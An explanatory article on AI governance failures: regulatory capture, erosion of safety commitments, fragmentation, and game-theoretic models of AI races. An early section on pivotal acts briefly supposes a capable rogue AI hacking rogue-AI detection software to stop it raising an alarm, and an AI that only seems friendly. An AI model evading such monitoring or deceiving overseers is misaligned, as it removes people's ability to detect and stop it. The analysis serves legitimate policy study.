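# How gradual collective approaches to AI risk fail: capture, erosion and fragmentation

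## Gradual collective approaches to AI risk and the ways they can fail

Gradual collective approaches to AI risk rely on many institutions working over years to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. Companies write safety rules for themselves, legislatures pass laws, governments and developers share tests, and states negotiate agreements. Nobody has to solve the whole problem, because supporters hope that enough partial measures will add up to lasting protection.

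Researchers call the dangerous stretch before then the *acute risk period*, when advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe because no lasting protection is yet in place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used the phrase in a strategy statement that came with a fundraising appeal. MIRI argued that humanity would need a stable period with time to think in order to choose a good long-run future. That would be impossible while artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, threatened a catastrophe within decades, and MIRI expected irreversible choices made under that pressure to go very badly. It therefore put ending the acute risk period first. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was through a single careful project with a lead over its rivals and an AI system just capable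 enough for the job. It considered other routes less likely to work, but likely enough to deserve some of the world's effort.

### One act or many

MIRI's favoured route leads to a *pivotal act*, one large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period. The term originally had a wider meaning. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, applies it to any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The stock example, from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is using an AGI to burn all the world's GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI. Yudkowsky said he put it that way to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

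Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed that humanity needs to change course but objected to relying on one company, person or machine for the whole change. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguished the outcome from the way people reach it. Its example was an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters stands ready to disable any hardware that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this system on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. But several states and companies could each supply a part, such as designing the emitters, building them or installing them on their own territory. Critch called this a *pivotal process*, meaning many actions by many people and institutions that together end the acute risk period.

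The main argument for the process is that even planning a pivotal act does harm. If a laboratory intends to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals have reason to fear a botched attempt and to hurry towards a pivotal act of their own. The laboratory must also hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders, and such people might turn against the laboratory too. Gradual steps spread across many institutions avoid much of this, because no single institution alarms the others by trying to remake the world. Critch granted that coordinating many actors takes more work, and he did not predict that the process would succeed, only that it would be safer and more practical than the act.

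One commenter replied that acts and processes may not be able to reach the same outcomes. For example, it is clear why a world where nobody else owns the hardware to build an AGI would be safe, and clear in principle how a powerful enough act could bring it about, but nobody had described a process that could. The general advantages of spreading the work don't matter without a concrete outcome that many actors can plausibly reach, and Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough.

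Others criticized the immune system itself. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader worried about false alarms, since a pulse weapon probably needs an explosive charge, and asked whether the system would fire at a suspect machine in China or Russia. Software able to detect rogue AI would have to be large and complex, so a capable AI might hack it and stop it from raising the alarm. Once the details are filled in, the distributed plan starts to require some of the force that Critch wanted to avoid.

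Defenders of gradual steering mostly concede that it is less powerful than a pivotal act, but argue that it is less risky. They argue that a pivotal act is likely to have large effects but much less certain to have good ones, since an all-powerful AI that only seemed friendly would also be pivotal. Better communication between laboratories does far less, but it helps in many possible futures and gives rivals little reason to race. One participant compared the task to making a nuclear power plant safe, which engineers do with layers of defence at many points rather than one heroic intervention. A sceptic replied that a policy may be safer in the sense that it causes no harm itself, yet still leave the world open to harm from elsewhere, especially if it slows careful developers and leaves careless ones in the lead.

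Neither side could settle whether many partial protections add up to a lasting one before somebody builds the dangerous system. But part of the answer depends on whether partial protections stay in place after institutions adopt them, which people can observe.

### The founding documents of 2023 and 2024

The White House voluntary commitments came first, in July 2023. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), named the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. In the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies made eight promises. They would

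- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, a practice known as red-teaming, with attention to biological weapons, hacking and self-replication;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
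- publish their models' capabilities and limits;
- give priority to research on social harms such as discrimination;
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Two clauses limit these promises. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also intended the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

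On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register. It invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team results. Until the department set its own limits, this duty covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to produce testing guidelines. The order required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission before training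 a model. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Two days after Biden signed, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries and meet again in 2024, but they set no threshold or penalty.

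Companies made the most demanding promise in May 2024, when sixteen of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a *safety framework*, a document describing which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each would define thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The signatories also repeated all eight White House promises in nearly the same words, which extended them to companies in Asia, Europe and the Gulf. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home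 government "as appropriate".

None of these documents describes a state of the world that would end the acute risk period, so the commenter's question to Critch applies to them too. The White House called its commitments only a first step towards binding obligations. The fair way to judge these documents is as steps, by whether each one held until something firmer replaced it.

### Five failures

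*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. For example, an agency that depends on AI developers' engineers to design its safety tests might end up requiring only tests that the developers' models already pass.

*Erosion* is the gradual weakening of a rule or promise through revision, delay or non-enforcement. For example, a *frontier developer* (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability) might pledge to stop at a certain danger threshold, then raise the threshold whenever a new model comes close to it.

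*Fragmentation* means that rules differ between jurisdictions or are missing in some, so no common standard covers every developer. The Bletchley signatories recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, so a company could face compulsory testing in one country and none in another.

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. After an accident, a developer might blame the outside testers, the testers might blame the regulator, and the regulator might say it had relied on the developer's own safety framework. The governments at Bletchley wrote that "all actors have a role to play", but added that frontier developers bear a particularly strong responsibility.

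Finally, *cooperation between states can stop in a crisis*. Two governments might exchange warnings about dangerous models for years, then close the channel the week their navies clash, when a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

These failures can make one another worse. A company can press for weaker rules at home by threatening to move to a laxer country, so fragmentation can speed erosion. They still need to be diagnosed separately, because one can occur without another. A captured agency may leave its written rules unchanged. Rules may also erode under an honest and energetic agency because the legislature keeps postponing them.

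### Telling failure from sensible revision

A change to a safety policy doesn't by itself show whether the policy is getting weaker or better. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists plans for updating the policy among the features that developers' policies share. Such updates are necessary because testing this year's models with methods from 2023 would give little protection. Three questions help to tell a failure from an improvement: whether protection against the stated danger fell, whether those who made the change disclosed their reason, and whether they replaced what they removed with something equally strong.

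The founding documents partly support the last two. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches might change and promised to explain any changes publicly. The White House signatories said that their promises would last until regulation covered the same issues, which amounts to a replacement rule.

Suppose a developer drops a written virology quiz from its safety framework and instead tests whether novices can complete real laboratory work with the model's help. The document may get shorter, but the protection grows, so this is revision. If the developer deletes its promise to halt dangerous training because a new law imposes the same duty, with fines, the law provides protection at least as strong as the promise did. If it deletes the promise and says openly that its competitors never made one, governments and customers can respond, but this is still erosion because nothing has replaced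 the lost protection. Deleting the promise without saying so is worse, because others go on relying on a safeguard that no longer exists.

Deciding what counts as "equal strength" takes some judgement. A law that requires companies to publish their safety frameworks covers the same subject as a promise to halt training, but it does not stop a dangerous model. The judgement is harder when a developer drops a safeguard because the danger turned out smaller than people feared. Little protection may be lost, but the developer benefits from making that claim, so its explanation needs evidence that outsiders can check.

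### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical evidence is the easiest to produce. With a game-theoretic model, researchers can prove that rational competitors will cut safety under stated conditions and identify which condition matters most, but they cannot establish that real companies meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments provide the best evidence on causes because they have real people face a shared danger and vary one thing at a time. However, the subjects are usually volunteers playing for small sums, so the results may not apply to cabinets or boards of directors.

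Much of the useful evidence on capture comes from interviews, lobbying records and comparisons of draft laws with companies' submissions. Insiders can describe how influence works in practice, but they have reputations to protect. A match between a company's request and the final law does not prove that the request influenced the law. Researchers can also score developers' published documents against their promises and track each revision. This can establish exactly what a company wrote, but it provides much less evidence of what its staff did, and a developer can raise its score by writing better documents.

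Case histories of companies and laws show the order of events and sometimes the motives. But the cases are few, and writers tend to pick the dramatic ones, so counting collapses is a poor way to estimate how often rules survive. In negotiating records, successive drafts show which clause negotiators dropped and, if the record is good, who objected to it. They seldom show what the objecting state would have accepted under more pressure.

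The only examples of cooperation on dangerous technology that lasted for decades and went through real crises are historical. Nuclear arms control is the usual comparison, but it is imperfect because governments built the weapons and could count missiles, whereas private companies build frontier AI and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

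## Game theory: why safety rules weaken under competition

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can explain why safety rules erode without assuming that anyone is reckless or dishonest. A developer may believe in its safety rules and still loosen them because it expects a less careful rival to win otherwise. Anthropic made this kind of collective-action argument when it changed its policy. Mathematical models can show how small a lead or how much hostility is enough to make developers loosen their rules.

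### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk.

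Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader picks safety s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − d. Going just below that level is worth about s − d to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. So the follower prefers to overtake when

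s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can't set its safety level s above d/e without losing the race. It has no reason to go lower, since that only makes its own AI more likely to fail. It therefore settles at s = d/e, or at 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Reducing enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.5. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could overtake it by setting its own safety level just under 0.6. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, compared with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for staying behind.

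Both teams would gain from a binding rule that required total safety. At enmity 0.4, the race gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.3, whereas the rule would give them 1 and 0.6. But if the leader adopts total safety voluntarily, the follower can overtake with safety just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.6.

In the model, each team chooses its precautions once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same point through a ratchet, with each team trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others. Outsiders would see a series of small revisions, as is usual when safety rules erode.

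### More teams and more information

For the general case, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For µ = 2 and enmity 1, the paper's formulas give these results:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
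|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

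Information does harm because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while teams that know nothing about capabilities have less to react to. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capabilities, including their own. Full information can still be safer than partial information when enmity and µ are both low.

This raises doubts about the commitments of 2023 and 2024, in which companies promised to publish their models' capabilities and share information about risks. But a team in this model can use information only to adjust its own safety, whereas real developers can also make agreements and need information to check whether others are keeping them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They saw more promise in reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, or in persuading teams to merge.

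### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether an agreement can hold depends on what each side would do if it were certain that the other was complying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the danger this creates.

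Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 2. One country's payoffs are then:

| Who accelerates | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country | 7 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival | 3 | 1 |

When the cost is 1, this is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by racing, whether the other shows restraint (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3), although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. When the cost is 3, it becomes an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt after a fable about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each country then does better by matching the other, whether the other shows restraint (6 rather than 5) or races (3 rather than 1).

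Verification, such as inspecting a rival's data centres, can solve the assurance game because the only obstacle is doubt about whether the rival will hold back. That doubt can be serious. With a cost of 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it thinks the odds are even, it should race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this even-odds test to identify the stag hunts in which cooperation is hard. Good inspections can raise a country's confidence in its rival from even odds to near certainty, and then neither side needs the threat of a penalty to comply.

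In the prisoner's dilemma, a country with proof that its rival is holding back still does better by breaking the agreement, because it gets 7 instead of 6. To make the agreement work, something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine greater than 1 for violations. Inspectors can help by detecting violations, but they aren't enough by themselves.

Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles, largely because they treat catastrophe differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits catastrophe, so a country that pauses alone always loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes catastrophe but finds that players race however large it is, because the shared cost cancels out of their decisions. The table shows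 that this reasoning holds when the rival is going to accelerate. A country then gains 2 by accelerating too, whether the cost is 1 or 3, because it bears that cost either way. If the rival would hold back, the cost doesn't cancel and can determine whether accelerating is worthwhile.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on an online forum, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to become a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens once the winner has more than a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but a worse loss makes it riskier to trust the rival, so the two sides would need stronger assurance.

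Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. States would race to build it only if they expected a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and losing control of it would be disastrous for whoever built it. So by default, both states should prefer that neither build it. The paper also describes how a state with these preferences might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, the United States will go ahead.

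These models mostly treat the players as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead gives one state a lead and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe very much, both race. If they fear it enough, both pause, though in some cases only if each trusts the other. Under other conditions, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Verification would not help then, since it would only confirm to the laggard that the leader had paused. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is more optimistic about a moratorium than most, although its result about laggards is a reason for pessimism.

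Assurance also gets harder as the number of players grows. If ten developers must all hold back and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten will is only about 35%. This is a serious problem for a pivotal process if a single defector can cause the catastrophe. A volunteer's dilemma is different because it needs only one willing member of the group.

### Restraint over repeated rounds

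Players who meet again can punish each other, which sometimes makes restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. The simplest such strategy is the *grim trigger*: hold back until the other side defects, then race forever. Let R be the payoff per round from joint restraint, T the payoff from defecting alone and P the payoff from a joint race. A player values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), while defecting is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint pays when

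δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Lecture notes from the University of Georgia give an example with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for a joint race, which puts the threshold for δ at (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one-half. The fraction δ can also stand for the probability of another round, so punishment deters less as the end of the game approaches.

A prize that ends the game makes this much worse, because the winner may never face punishment. Abraham and colleagues studied the case in which AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round and the game then stops. Leaving out the profits from ordinary AI progress along the way, their grim-trigger condition reduces to

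(chance of AGI this round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

A defector benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival accelerates too, and both then suffer the losses of a dangerous race. In the earlier example, where the gain was 2 and the loss 1, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50%. If the loss falls to 0.2, that chance must be below 10%. Ordinary profits can help sustain restraint if both sides earn more by holding back than by racing, but they matter less the sooner AGI is likely to arrive.

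Abraham and colleagues assumed that the chance of AGI stays constant. If it rises as the technology improves, restraint may work for years and then collapse when the danger is greatest. It could collapse even earlier if both sides know in which round this will happen. In the round before, neither would have any future cooperation to protect, so both would defect then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. But people rarely reason this far, and in experiments with a known number of rounds, they tend to cooperate until near the end.

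The outlook is better if the race has no final prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled such a race between two AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, and its profits grow with its capability. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits permanently. The question is whether the firms will pace themselves to stay level with safety research.

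Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate, averaged in a particular way over the race, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the other firm is not. Between these boundaries, either can happen. In this middle range, the threat to race forever after any breach deters both firms from racing, since both earn more from joint pacing than from joint racing. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

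Self-interest restrains these firms only when the danger to their own profits is large enough. The model leaves out harm to the public, so a risk that seems tolerable to the firms could still be intolerable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about this harm would find it easier to slow down.

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they find that transparency can help sustain pacing. If a firm can hide a new model until it deploys it, a defector can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing then survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Transparency helps because it lets firms punish defection, which was impossible in the one-shot race. If firms published their capabilities but had no way to respond to defection, that might just intensify competition.

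Repeating the game doesn't always help, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-round game in which the United States and China each end up sabotaging the other. Adding repeated rounds, destabilising new weapons or pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became possible only when the model included shared dangers that accumulate over time.

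### Evolutionary models and regulatory markets

Evolutionary game theory models a population whose members copy whatever works for others, without needing to calculate their best strategy. This may be closer to how companies pick up habits. Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) used it to study an AI race that takes a set number of development rounds. Safe players spend resources on precautions and advance at normal speed. Unsafe players skip the precautions and advance k times as fast, but they risk a disaster that harms only themselves.

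Suppose the prize is so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters, and let r be the chance that an unsafe player suffers a disaster. Two unsafe players finish k times sooner than two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r, so they would jointly do better by being safe when k(1 − r) < 1. However, an unsafe player that meets a safe one can take the whole prize instead of half, so copying tends to spread safety only when 3k(1 − r) < 1. If being unsafe makes players 1.5 times as fast, they would jointly gain from safety once r exceeds about 33%, but they would tend to adopt it only once r exceeds about 78%.

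*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) calls the intermediate range of risk the dilemma zone. Below that zone, it classes compulsory precautions as over-regulation because they slow companies down for too little benefit. But its measure of social benefit adds up only the companies' own payoffs. Counting harm to the public would justify precautions at lower levels of risk.

Bova and colleagues used the model to test *regulatory markets*, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. A regulator can invest in good testing or save money and detect nothing. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, good testing doesn't last. It persuades companies to behave safely, so regulators have no unsafe companies left to catch and earn no bounties to pay for the testing. Regulators then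 cut back on testing, and companies go back to taking risks.

The paper recommends paying regulators every time unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. This rewards deterrence, but the government has to be able to discover what its regulators missed. The model also matches each company with a regulator, whose testing quality the company can see, so companies cannot shop around for a lenient one.

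Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) compared evolutionary models with human behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, paired players each chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far. Unsafe steps raised a player's own chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe play was weaker, because the effect's statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included each player's opening move.

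The accompanying model therefore included players who copy their opponent's last move as well as players who are always safe or always unsafe. When players strongly imitated successful strategies, always playing unsafe won at the lowest risk level. At 60% risk, the best strategy was to open with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to open safely and then copy. This suggests that early moves matter, because one unsafe opening can set off a series of unsafe replies. But the model fitted people's choices best when its players only weakly imitated success and often switched strategy at random, so payoffs explain only part of people's behaviour.

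### What the models leave out

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social setting. For example, a team in the Armstrong model gains nothing from a reputation for care. If customers or governments prefer a careful developer, cutting safety may make the prize easier to win but also smaller. That would encourage restraint, provided that outsiders can tell who is careful.

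The model also treats each team's capability as fixed, whereas a real company's capability depends on staff who can object or leave. In 2024, several safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories, including from OpenAI's Superalignment team, over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. A company that expects to lose good engineers has less to gain from cutting corners, but once they have left, fewer people remain to resist further cuts to safety.

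Liability would change the calculation more directly. In the Armstrong model, a disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever caused it. If the team responsible also had to pay damages equal to half the value of success, then with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, overtaking would become much less attractive to the follower, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.89. This works for accidents that leave a solvent company and a working court, but it adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would destroy the company anyway.

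Smaller accidents can also cause *shared losses*. Abraham and colleagues suggest that hasty development might lead to minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, so speeding up would be less help in winning the race. Their model leaves this out, and the model by Han and colleagues assumes that an accident harms only the unsafe developer. In practice, one developer's accident could bring stricter rules for the whole industry, so even a ruthless competitor would have some reason to want its rivals to take precautions.

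## Political economy: captured regulators, vetoes and uncovered developers

Developers that cannot hold back on their own could ask a government to restrain them all at once. Game theory explains why they might want this, but not whether the government would write a good rule, get it past its opponents and apply it to everyone who matters. Political economy, the study of how private interests and political institutions shape public decisions, addresses those questions. Its theories describe how an industry can shape rules to serve its own interests, how one reluctant state can limit an agreement, and how a rule can leave most of the danger in place even if it works on most developers.

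### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Companies would like to use the government's powers to tax, forbid and compel. They often prefer limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler estimated that American quotas on oil imports cost the country at least $5 billion a year, although the oil industry would have been just as satisfied with half that sum in cash.

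Stigler explained why voters don't stop such costly policies partly by drawing on Mancur Olson's work on why some groups organise and others don't, according to the economics publication ProMarket (2021). Suppose an outside safety test would cost five AI developers $20 million a year each and would be worth $2 a year to each of 100 million citizens. The test would be worth $200 million to the public and cost the developers $100 million. But a single developer would save money by spending $10 million on a lobbying campaign that blocked it, even if the other four contributed nothing. A citizen with only $2 at stake has little reason to spend an evening reading the proposal, and would benefit from the test whether or not they helped campaign for it. In Stigler's account, a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes determined opponents of all ten and gains little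 support from grateful voters.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, and where railways carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed less well on long hauls. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler also tested the theory on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but the results were weak and disappointed him.

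Critics think the theory claims too much, and another essay in ProMarket lists this first among the article's five main weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's work, defends a milder version, in which rules that help the public can still favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business.

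### What the regulator doesn't know

An AI regulator may also depend on developers for what it knows about their models. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a similar dependence in the regulation of a monopoly. The company knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress doesn't and relies on an agency that only sometimes finds proof. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds, and Congress can't distinguish this from an honest failure to find any. Congress then has to allow for the possibility that costs are high, and a low-cost company keeps the difference.

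The company can share this gain with officials through the prospect of a job, through friendship, or by not criticising the agency in public. Suppose an AI developer would lose $100 million if the agency revealed proof that its model was dangerous. Favours are an inefficient form of payment, so suppose also that the developer must spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1. It can then offer them favours they value at up to $50 million. The government can outbid it by rewarding officials for disclosure, or it can reduce what the developer stands to gain from concealment. The threat of collusion can therefore distort policy even if no official ever accepts a favour. Laffont and Tirole find that it leads governments to reduce the stakes, for example by weakening the company's financial incentive to cut costs.

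In this model, a group's power depends on its wealth, its organisation and whether it gains from the government's ignorance. A group that does has an advantage over an equally rich group that gains from disclosure. This favours a developer with something to hide. But the model assumes that Congress itself serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification.

Capture may not require favours. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how companies can gain control of a rule by overwhelming the agency with technical detail. American courts limit the length of briefs, but agencies must consider everything that people submit on a proposed rule. If developers file 20,000 pages about a testing standard, an analyst who reads 200 pages a day needs 100 working days to read them all. A charity with one analyst and a 60-day deadline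 will probably give up. The agency then hears mainly from the developers, who can also threaten to sue if it ignores a point. Wagner argued that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Wagner's proposed remedies include having judges defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part, and letting agency experts draft ideas early without the threat of litigation.

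The danger of capture is greater in AI because companies hold so much of the expertise. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel points out that developers can mislead a regulator by sharing only the evidence that suits them. Hiring from industry helps with expertise but creates other risks. Some evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year of office, though other studies find that companies often prefer to hire the tougher regulators. Von Knebel recommends that governments build their own expertise so they can check what companies tell them.

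Reiss (2014) argued that calling a close relationship between regulators and companies "capture" condemns it before anyone has examined its benefits. Companies often know things that nobody else does, and they are more willing to share them with a friendly regulator. An agency that refused to talk to developers would avoid their influence but might learn about a dangerous capability only after release.

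### What it takes to prove capture

Since companies and regulators have good reasons to talk, contact between them proves little. Nor does a favourable outcome, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter standard. They define capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should

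- give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Suppose an agency proposes mandatory outside testing of AI models, but its final rule lets developers test their own models instead. To show that developers captured the agency, critics would need evidence that outside tests catch enough dangers to justify their cost, and documents showing that developers pressed for the change and that their pressure caused it. If the agency changed its mind because outside testers leaked model weights during a trial, the change wasn't capture, even though developers wanted it.

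By this standard, much of what Wagner describes would not count as capture, because it can happen without intent. The public gets the same skewed rule either way, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Punishing misconduct won't help if the cause is a procedure that rewards long submissions.

The standard is also very hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves admit that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Their closest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler had accused of not allowing a single new trunk airline since 1938, but they found the proof incomplete even there. They accept that they may miss some real cases, but consider finding capture where there is none the more common mistake. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that an agency is independent.

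They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. A weakly captured AI agency would still be worth having and repairing.

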